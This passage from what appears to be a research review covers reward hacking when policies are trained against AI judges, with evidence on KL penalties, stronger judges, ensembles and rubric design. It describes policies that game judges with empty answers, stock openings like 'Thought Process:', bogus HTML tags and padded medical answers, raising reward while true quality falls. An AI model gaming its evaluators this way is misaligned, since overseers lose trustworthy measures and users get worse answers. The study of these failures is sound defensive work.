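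In a majority-vote run described by Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the average reward kept rising.

### Why a rare error can end in collapse

In the invented example, when answers that fool the judge were rarer, the collapse came later but still happened. Training can likewise spread a feature from a few of a real policy's answers to nearly all of them.

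Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, each present in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers before training. When the checker accepted any answer containing "reason step by", the policy learned to repeat the prompt over and over, and its final accuracy was 2%. The phrase had appeared in 12.8% of the starting answers, so the checker initially accepted only about one wrong answer in eight. Accepting a random half of all wrong answers had lowered the same model's accuracy by only six points.

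In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted answers close to the true value and made it accept only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. This lowered the starting error rate, but the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The one-sided error may have taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

The outcome depended largely on how often a phrase initially appeared and whether answers containing it were more accurate than average. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of answers, which tended to be slightly less accurate than the rest. The policy learned to give correct answers without it and reached 89%. Answers containing "Reason step by" were less accurate by almost the same amount, but the phrase was twice as common, and it led to collapse. Phrases associated with higher accuracy usually led to a plateau, even when they were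 fairly rare.

A trick can also be too rare for the policy to find. Each of the main runs used 256 answers per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 in total. A policy that used a trick in one answer in a million throughout a run would have a 12% chance of using it at least once. An instruction-tuned model in the same study never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect on it. A longer run, or a policy that gives more varied answers, is more likely to find a rare trick.

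### How often real judges have exploitable errors

Nobody has measured what share of real judges' errors a policy can learn to exploit. The nearest evidence comes from audits that Gupta and Joshi collected, which used fixed sets of answers. On one mathematics benchmark, a program that compared answers with a key rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The language model's J is therefore about 0.5, which would be good enough if its errors were random.

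Some of these errors clearly aren't random. In another study in the synthesis, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted answers consisting only of a punctuation mark or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:" 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. In a training run against a vulnerable judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted.

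*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a less complete failure. Its policy earned a reward only when three judges all accepted an answer. During training, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which wasn't used in the reward, was even higher and rose from 56% to 85%. The policy had learned to persuade judges while its true accuracy stayed the same.

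Plesner and colleagues also replaced their unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy finished at 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the score the judge gave it kept rising. The final 0.652 was still well above the untrained model's 0.487. Each result comes from a single run, and Plesner and colleagues didn't identify what the policy had exploited.

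Persistent errors in a real checker can also do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied existing flaws in a published set of programming tests. They reported that the flaws raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on held-out problems, and that the policy didn't exploit them more over 800 steps. Exploiting a gap in one problem's tests usually doesn't help the model on the next problem, whereas a judge that accepts empty answers may accept them on every problem.

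Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. Their table of training outcomes includes five studies of learned judges with natural errors. In all five, true performance stalled or fell in at least some runs, though researchers may have picked judges that were easy to fool. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

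Exploitable errors still lack a theory comparable to the one for random errors. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. If the false-positive rate has risen sharply, the policy may have found an exploitable error, or it may have become more capable, which can make its wrong answers harder to detect.

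## Whether limiting optimization keeps training short of the decline

Developers limit optimization mainly by penalizing the policy's KL divergence, setting a fixed cap on it, or stopping training early. These methods might keep the policy on the plateau, or they might only delay the decline.

In theory, a penalty can stop the policy as well as slow it down. The reweighting formula gives one best policy for each penalty strength β, and once training reaches that policy, moving further would not improve the penalized objective. For the invented judge in the first section, the plateau corresponds to β between about 0.08 and 0.25. With a penalty in that range, the policy would stay on the plateau however long training lasted, but the range can't be found from the judge's score.

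The developer also has to set the cap precisely. A policy that gave only correct answers would be 0.69 nats from the starting policy. With the cap at that distance, the allowed policy that the judge scores highest gives fooling answers 5% of the time. Raising the cap to 1.2 nats increases this to 29%.

In practice, penalties have sometimes failed even to keep the policy from drifting. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping training earlier, and Liu and colleagues saw similar hacking at every penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1.

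### Errors with heavy and light tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treated a judge's score as the true value plus an error, and asked how often the error is enormous. An error has a *light tail* if large values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution, and a *heavy tail* if they become rare more slowly.

Suppose the judge's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, which is a heavy tail. A policy could behave as before 99% of the time and give answers with errors above 1,000 the other 1% of the time. This would raise its average score by at least 10. The starting policy gave such answers one time in a billion, but the new policy's KL divergence from it is only about 0.15 nats, because the new policy still gives them rarely. If the new policy instead gave answers with errors above a million one time in 100,000, its average score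 would also rise by at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

The policy can keep raising its score this way indefinitely, whatever the size of the KL penalty. But it almost always behaves as it did before training, so if true value has a light tail, the policy is hardly any better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

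The same trick fails when the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Giving 1% of answers errors above 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats, and raising the average error by 10 requires at least 50. Kwa and colleagues proved that true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens if true value and error are independent and both have light tails. This also requires that true value has no upper limit, so the result doesn't apply to answers that are simply right or wrong.

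The light-tail result requires independence, unlike the heavy-tail result, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors seem to violate it. In their counterexample, a judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but adds random noise to middling ones. The noise averages zero, yet nearly all the highest scores go to middling answers that received large positive noise. Kwa and colleagues say the true value approaches zero, the starting average, as optimization increases. Direct calculation gives a limit one standard deviation above that, but under either figure the true value stops growing.

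They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and, for the larger model, 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. They also ran an automated search for strings with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The highest-scoring string from the search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, and no search could cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

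Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of a heavy tail, they raised a judge's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping their signs and order, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the result. With a KL penalty, gold reward, as measured by another reward model, rose and then collapsed. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily, it rose and leveled off. Part of this stability may come from a stronger penalty, because they gave every penalty the same weight and Rényi divergence of the orders they used is never smaller than KL divergence.

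Many AI judges can't produce a heavy tail, because their scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. It doesn't prevent an ordinary collapse like the one with the invented judge, whose scores never exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues measured came from a dependence between error and true value rather than a heavy tail. For most AI judges, then, the shape of the tail probably matters less than whether the policy can cause the errors.

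With bounded scores, the safe amount of optimization can also vary by prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how many of a prompt's candidate answers score near the top, and selects more cautiously when many do. The paper reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, though the method picks among finished answers and doesn't train a policy.

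### How much optimization the data can support

A judge trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a ceiling on what the policy can gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The gain is the increase in average gold reward over the starting policy, and σ is the standard deviation of gold reward among possible answers. K is the KL budget in nats, and M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge. The probability p that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt is a rough stand-in for how well comparisons generalize across prompts. The formula takes the smaller of the two terms, so the ceiling depends on whichever limits the gain more, optimization or data.

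The proof assumes that each answer's gold reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and that the starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards. For the optimization half, a standard inequality states that for any positive number s,

s × gain ≤ K + log(starting average of exp(s × (reward − mean))).

For normal rewards, the last term is at most s²σ²/2. Dividing by s gives gain ≤ K/s + sσ²/2. This bound is tightest at s = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

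In the data half of the argument, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy finds the top answer among about 2pM normal draws, and that answer's expected advantage is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Suppose p is 0.005. With 100,000 comparisons, 2pM is 1,000 and its logarithm is about 6.9. With 100 million comparisons, the logarithm is about 13.8.

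| KL budget (nats) | Ceiling with 100,000 comparisons | Ceiling with 100 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0σ | 2.0σ |
| 4.5 | 3.0σ | 3.0σ |
| 6.9 | 3.7σ | 3.7σ |
| 13.8 | 3.7σ | 5.3σ |
| 30 | 3.7σ | 5.3σ |

With the smaller dataset, optimization beyond 6.9 nats can't raise the ceiling. Doubling that limit takes a thousand times as much data and raises the ceiling by only 41%. Each further nat of useful optimization requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons, so the data needed grows exponentially with the amount of optimization.

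This ceiling is only an upper bound, so even where it is flat, a real policy can fall far below 3.7σ once it passes the best K. But Aouad and colleagues proved that, with well-chosen comparisons, an ideal judge would stay within a constant factor of a similar ceiling at every budget. That judge scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so an answer gets only an average score if the comparisons give no information about it. The judges that Gao and colleagues trained evidently lacked this property, since their policies produced answers that the judges overrated.

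To test the effect of the amount of training data, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, then optimized by best-of-n or by applying the reweighting formula directly to those answers. For each judge, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any amount of optimization.

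A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks (R²) when the labels were free of noise, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of them. Each fit used ten judges and two free parameters. A log M curve often fitted almost as well. For the smallest judge, its R² was 0.990, compared with 0.992 for the √(log M) curve and 0.571 for a straight line in M.

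These fits are good evidence that peak gold reward grows very slowly with data. They don't test what happens after the peak, and the experiment didn't train a policy. A developer also can't calculate the right KL budget from the formula, because p is an idealization that nobody has measured for a real judge.

### A rule for stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring gold reward during training. It represents each policy as a point determined by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Together, the possible policies form a many-sided solid, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. Training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, then along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward.

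In an invented example, accuracy and flattery each run from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5. The judge's score is twice the accuracy plus the flattery, while true value is twice the accuracy minus the flattery. The steepest path raises accuracy twice as fast as flattery, so accuracy reaches its limit of 1 when flattery is 0.75. By then, true value has risen from 0.5 to 1.25. After that, only flattery can increase, so the judge's score keeps rising while true value falls to 1.

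The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues relies on the proxy rising more slowly after each wall. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the rule stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its initial rate. In the example, the angle is about 53°, so the threshold is 80% of the initial rate. The gain drops to 45% of that rate after the wall, so the rule stops training exactly at the wall.

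The early-stopping rule was tested in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs without the rule, but never fell with it. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule has to be cautious because it guards against a decline for every possible true reward within the angle θ, including many that would have kept rising.

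It also requires an upper limit on the angle θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the developer sets that limit too low. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments. This would be hard for a language model, since the "situations" include every partly written answer. A developer who can collect enough expert judgments to estimate θ might do better to use them to check the policy directly.

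### KL penalties in recent training

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested KL penalties on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models using either an exact rule or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to judge whether answers were correct. The language model was given the right answer, but policies still learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The table shows true accuracy after training.

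| Source of reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Exact rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

With an AI judge, the larger policy collapsed without the KL penalty and improved with it, which is the best evidence here in the penalty's favor. With the exact rule instead of the judge, the penalty did not help one policy and harmed the other. This may explain why developers have been dropping it. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models left out the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Dropping it is much riskier with an AI judge.

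The *gradient penalty* in the last column discourages the policy from settling where a small change in its weights would sharply change its reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often sit on narrow peaks in reward, but they acknowledge that a hack on a broad, flat peak could escape the penalty.

Another of their experiments suggests that the outcome depends on how a policy moves away from its starting point, as well as how far. They periodically reset the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy, which in theory should have the same effect as using a weaker penalty throughout. On a summarization task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a gold reward model, and no fixed penalty strength did as well. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar result for robots trained on visual rewards, where how far the policies had moved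 from the start didn't explain the differences in outcome.

A penalty can also limit real learning. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Among the answers a judge accepts, a strong penalty preserves the starting policy's mix of correct answers and wrong answers that fool the judge. That helps if training would have made the mix worse, but in this setting training without the penalty was suppressing the answers that fool the judge.

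Small penalties seem mainly to delay the decline. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a penalty weight of 0.005 moderately slowed the collapse in training that rewarded the policy's own confidence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies a common implementation of the penalty that doesn't restrain the policy at all, so faulty code may also explain some null results.

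### How far training moves a model

The published measurements come from small runs, and frontier developers don't seem to release theirs. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), KL divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run on grade-school mathematics. It reached only 0.003 in a run on harder problems, which barely changed the policy. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that most fine-tuning settings stayed within 0.3 nats per token. An 8-billion-parameter model in *On a few pitfalls* also stayed close to its starting point when trained on mathematics, though the paper speculates that long runs move models much further.

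A small KL divergence per token can add up to a large total. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token (*Sparse but Critical*, 2026), so an average of 0.3 nats per token over 500 tokens comes to 150 nats.

An exploit may require very little KL divergence from the starting model. If a phrase that fools the judge appears in one answer in eight, a policy can learn to put it in every answer with a divergence of about 2 nats. Useful learning can also require little divergence. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed models most at the opening tokens of an answer, and that for one 14-billion-parameter model, it added little accuracy beyond what the right opening achieved alone. A tight cap on divergence might therefore preserve much of the benefit of training, but it could also allow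 the policy to learn openings that fool the judge.

A developer can find a good stopping point or penalty strength by measuring true quality at some checkpoints rather than throughout training. If experts grade 200 answers from each of ten checkpoints, the developer can estimate each checkpoint's accuracy to within about 7 percentage points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline of a point or two. A developer can afford 2,000 expert grades for short answers, but for long agent tasks may have to guess when true quality peaks or trust another judge to find the peak.

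## Whether better judging prevents the decline

If one judge is reliable enough to find the peak, a developer might as well train against it from the start. A better training judge should leave the policy fewer errors to exploit. Developers could improve the judge by using a stronger model, having several models vote, or writing a more detailed rubric. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, larger non-reasoning judges mostly raised and delayed the peak. Better judging might also end the measured decline by moving the damage to something nobody measures.

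### A stronger judge with the same rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted rubric, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned. In each subject, they used GPT-4o mini as the judge in one run and the stronger gpt-oss-120b in another, keeping all other settings the same.

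The gold measure was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which marked the same answers as the training judge with the same rubrics. A criterion earned gold credit only if all three models marked it as met. Any gap between the judge's score and the panel's therefore came from how they applied the rubric. To track this gap, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met in the past 25 steps and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

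| | GPT-4o mini as judge | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel majority before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with panel majority before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score (0.214 before training) | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
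| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the judge's reward rose steeply while the panel's leveled off. In medicine, the panel's reward climbed from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 350, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, a mild decline that preserved about 85% of the peak gain. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the judge's and panel's scores stayed close, and the HealthBench score, graded here by GPT-4.1, barely fell from its peak. Over this amount of training, the stronger judge removed almost all of the measured decline.

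The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, still made exploitable errors. The team sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by type. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. About 36% of the cases involved answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% involved answers that left the required point unstated, and 29% involved answers that were merely related to it. A model trained for longer might exploit the stronger judge in the same ways.

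The panel may also share errors with gpt-oss-120b. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. The panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts (macro-F1), gpt-oss-120b scored 80, and GPT-4o mini scored 75 to 76. By this test, the panel is no better than the judge it was checking. The policy that refused to write essays had completely fooled gpt-oss-120b, so that judge's close agreement with the panel is only moderately reassuring.

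The paper's judge-free diagnostic avoids this problem during training. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the diagnostic measures how much less probable those answers become under the policy when the rubric is removed. The gap narrows as the policy learns what the rubrics typically require. In all four runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while GPT-4o mini's reward kept rising until about the end. However, the diagnostic can only show whether the policy has learned to satisfy the rubric, and the rubric may describe a good answer poorly.

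### What the rubric leaves out

A test of the rubrics compared the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained against gpt-oss-120b. The three-model panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. Overall quality fell from 4.9 to 3.9.

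The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a symptom or a disclaimer, and only 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

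A stronger judge reduced this damage too. In medicine, overall quality judged without the rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o mini and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31. But some of the measured loss may reflect the panel's instructions for judging without a rubric, which were to look especially for factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Those priorities are sensible for medical advice, but a panel with other instructions might have penalized errors less.

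### How a rubric adds up its points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an even larger reversal and attributes it to adding up points. On a thirty-item rubric, telling a parent to go to the emergency room may earn little more than suggesting fluids, so a policy that often misses the urgent decision can make up the points with easy extras.

The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, with the small model Doubao-mini as the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded Qwen3-4B's answers in two ways. *Coverage* was the HealthBench score on criteria written for each question, similar to the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* was the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were never used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

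Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the training, most of the fall came within the first 50 of 300 steps. The trained policy had become much worse at giving the right advice clearly. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. But it had lost little medical knowledge, as its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with known answers, fell only from 65.2% to 62.6%.

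The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups the criteria into two to five *protocol-level* dimensions, such as ruling out an emergency or deciding where the patient should go. The judge gives credit for a dimension only if the answer meets all of its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the criteria are independent, the reward for meeting one of them more often is

the dimension's share of the weight × the chance that the answer meets all its other criteria.

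Suppose a dimension has four equally weighted criteria. If the policy meets each of the other three 90% of the time, improving on the fourth raises the reward 2.9 times as much as it would under simple addition. If the policy meets each of them only half the time, the gain is half what it would be under addition, and if it never meets one of them, there is no gain. Easy extras therefore add little or nothing to the reward unless the policy also gets the difficult decision right.

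The team tried many variations, all graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added up, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Added up, with critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
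| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Added up, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |
| ProRubric, plus a small KL penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points and slightly improved coverage. But in medicine it did no better than having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall rating, which Gunjal and colleagues had already found to work best. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points on a broader measure of appropriateness, compared with at most 3.2 for the simpler changes.

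Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this kind of reversal to missing criteria, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing the scores for each criterion. The table suggests that both matter. Including one more criterion, that the policy answer the question in a way that suits the person asking, recovered 8.2 points even when scores were still summed. The regrouped rubric with that criterion recovered 17.1 points. However, the new criterion resembles the physicians' own, so the policy was partly trained to meet the standard used to test it.

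The KL penalty worked well only when combined with the better reward. Together they kept most of the untrained model's appropriateness and nearly half of ProRubric's gain in coverage. With the added-up reward, the same penalty left appropriateness at 27.9.

Light optimization against the original rubrics may have been safe. When the team fine-tuned the model on published answers, each the highest-scoring of six under the rubrics, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and the HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. Some of this gain may come from the quality of the models that wrote the answers. The fine-tuned model also lost five points on GPQA-Diamond.

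On the broader measure, training with added-up rubrics raised appropriateness by 16.0 points in writing but lowered it by 28.9 in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. Judges comparing writing samples without a rubric also almost always preferred the trained policy. In science, the judges disagreed about whether training had helped. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 99% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the extra length. A developer using either judge alone would have been confident in the result.

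### Several judges

Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose a given trick has a 10% chance of earning an undeserved high score from each of five judges, independently of the others. If the policy's reward is the lowest of the five scores, the trick works about once in 100,000 attempts. If the judges always make the same mistakes, it works 10% of the time, as it would with one judge.

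*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model was the gold standard, and in some experiments a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The team tried combining the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

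With best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500, gold reward never declined when using the two cautious rules, but it did decline when using the plain average with noisy labels. With PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it over 3,000 steps. Preventing the decline with a single judge required a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially reduced gold reward.

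Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained judges on human preferences and compared groups that shared a pretrained model with groups whose members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model then judged the resulting best-of-n summaries against the starting model's. Summaries chosen by the average of five separately pretrained judges won 90% of the time, versus 87.3% for five judges that shared pretraining and 85.3% for a typical single judge.

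But the policies still learned tricks that every judge rewarded. The share of helpful-dialogue answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that judges may all extrapolate the same way when answers move far from the judges' training data. The judges then confidently make the same mistake, so a penalty for disagreement doesn't help.

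Judges from different developers can also fail together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average confidence of four evaluators: the Qwen model being trained and frozen models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* reports that if the judges all doubt the same kind of correct answer, a jury doesn't stop the trained model from learning to refuse questions.

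Recent measurements suggest that shared errors are common. If n equally correlated judges have an average error correlation of ρ, together they provide about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However large n becomes, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the truth. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. People often disagree about these questions, though, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

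Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on pairs of answers where the better one was known. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. With that correlation and an 8% error rate, when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

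Better models may therefore add less variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Weaker judges can add variety but may lower accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined five small open models with six frontier ones, the group was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9. Its majority vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly better than the six frontier models alone (90.0%) but worse than the best three (93.3%).

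All of these correlations come from fixed sets of questions. Training can make the problem worse because the policy moves towards outputs that the judges all overrate, as happened with the three-judge reward in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.

### Better in absolute terms or better than the policy

A judge improves in absolute terms if it grades a fixed set of answers more accurately. It improves relative to the policy if it gets better at grading what that policy can write. Replacing GPT-4o mini with gpt-oss-120b while keeping the same policy improved the judge in both senses, as did using larger judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Such experiments can't show which improvement helped. Changing the policy while keeping the judge fixed changes only the judge's ability relative to the policy.

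Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o mini. Larger policies earned more reward from the panel, but for all three, the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose by roughly 25 percentage points from about 39%. Gao and colleagues found a similar result with the two policy sizes they tested. In these experiments, a more capable policy didn't exploit the judge noticeably faster.

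The rubric may have kept GPT-4o mini from being outmatched. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model saw the medical rubric before answering, the panel scored its answers at 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubric. A judge with the rubric therefore has a lot of information that the policy lacks, even if the policy is equally capable. A stronger policy might gain more of an advantage on tasks where the judge has to work out what a good answer contains.

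Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested fine-tuned judges on competition mathematics. They trained the judges on answers from models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, then had them compare answers from models that solved 42% to 50%. Across nine combinations of model and training method, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on the stronger models' answers. Training judges on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The losses are modest, but they suggest that a fixed judge becomes less reliable as the policy improves, although the experiment didn't use the judges to train a policy.

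*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* reports that, within one model family, policies hacked weaker judges sooner. The hacks didn't seem to depend on the judges' arithmetic errors, which the weakest and strongest judges made about equally often. The paper lists the lack of a clean test of a judge weaker than the policy as a limitation.

Some evidence supports the claim that broad competence is enough. Arunkumar and colleagues found that a flawed checker did no harm in training when it preserved the ranking of answers, and one such checker was a language model. The gpt-oss-120b runs also show that a competent judge can keep rubric scores accurate for hundreds of steps. But the judge's competence at applying the rubric didn't stop those policies from getting worse in ways the rubric barely covered, and competent judges often make the same mistakes as each other.

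These experiments also leave out a case that matters to developers, in which the policy acts as its own judge, as at DeepSeek. Such a judge can improve in absolute terms without becoming stronger than the policy. To test whether this is enough, researchers could train a series of increasingly capable models, each against a frozen copy of itself, and compare how far gold reward falls after its peak. If the fall shrank as the models improved, a more capable judge would help even without an advantage over the policy. If the fall stayed the same, developers would need a judge with some advantage, such as a reference answer, more time to check the work, or better tools.

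## Whether an opposing critic or a changing judge prevents the decline

The collapse argument leaves out critics and changes to the judge. A critic is a second model that searches the policy's answers for mistakes, which could also give the judge an advantage. If the critic is as capable as the policy and improves along with it, a weak judge might stay useful even though its own weights never change. Developers can also revise the judge or its rubric during training, so that a trick stops earning reward once it becomes common in the policy's answers.

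### A critic trained alongside the policy

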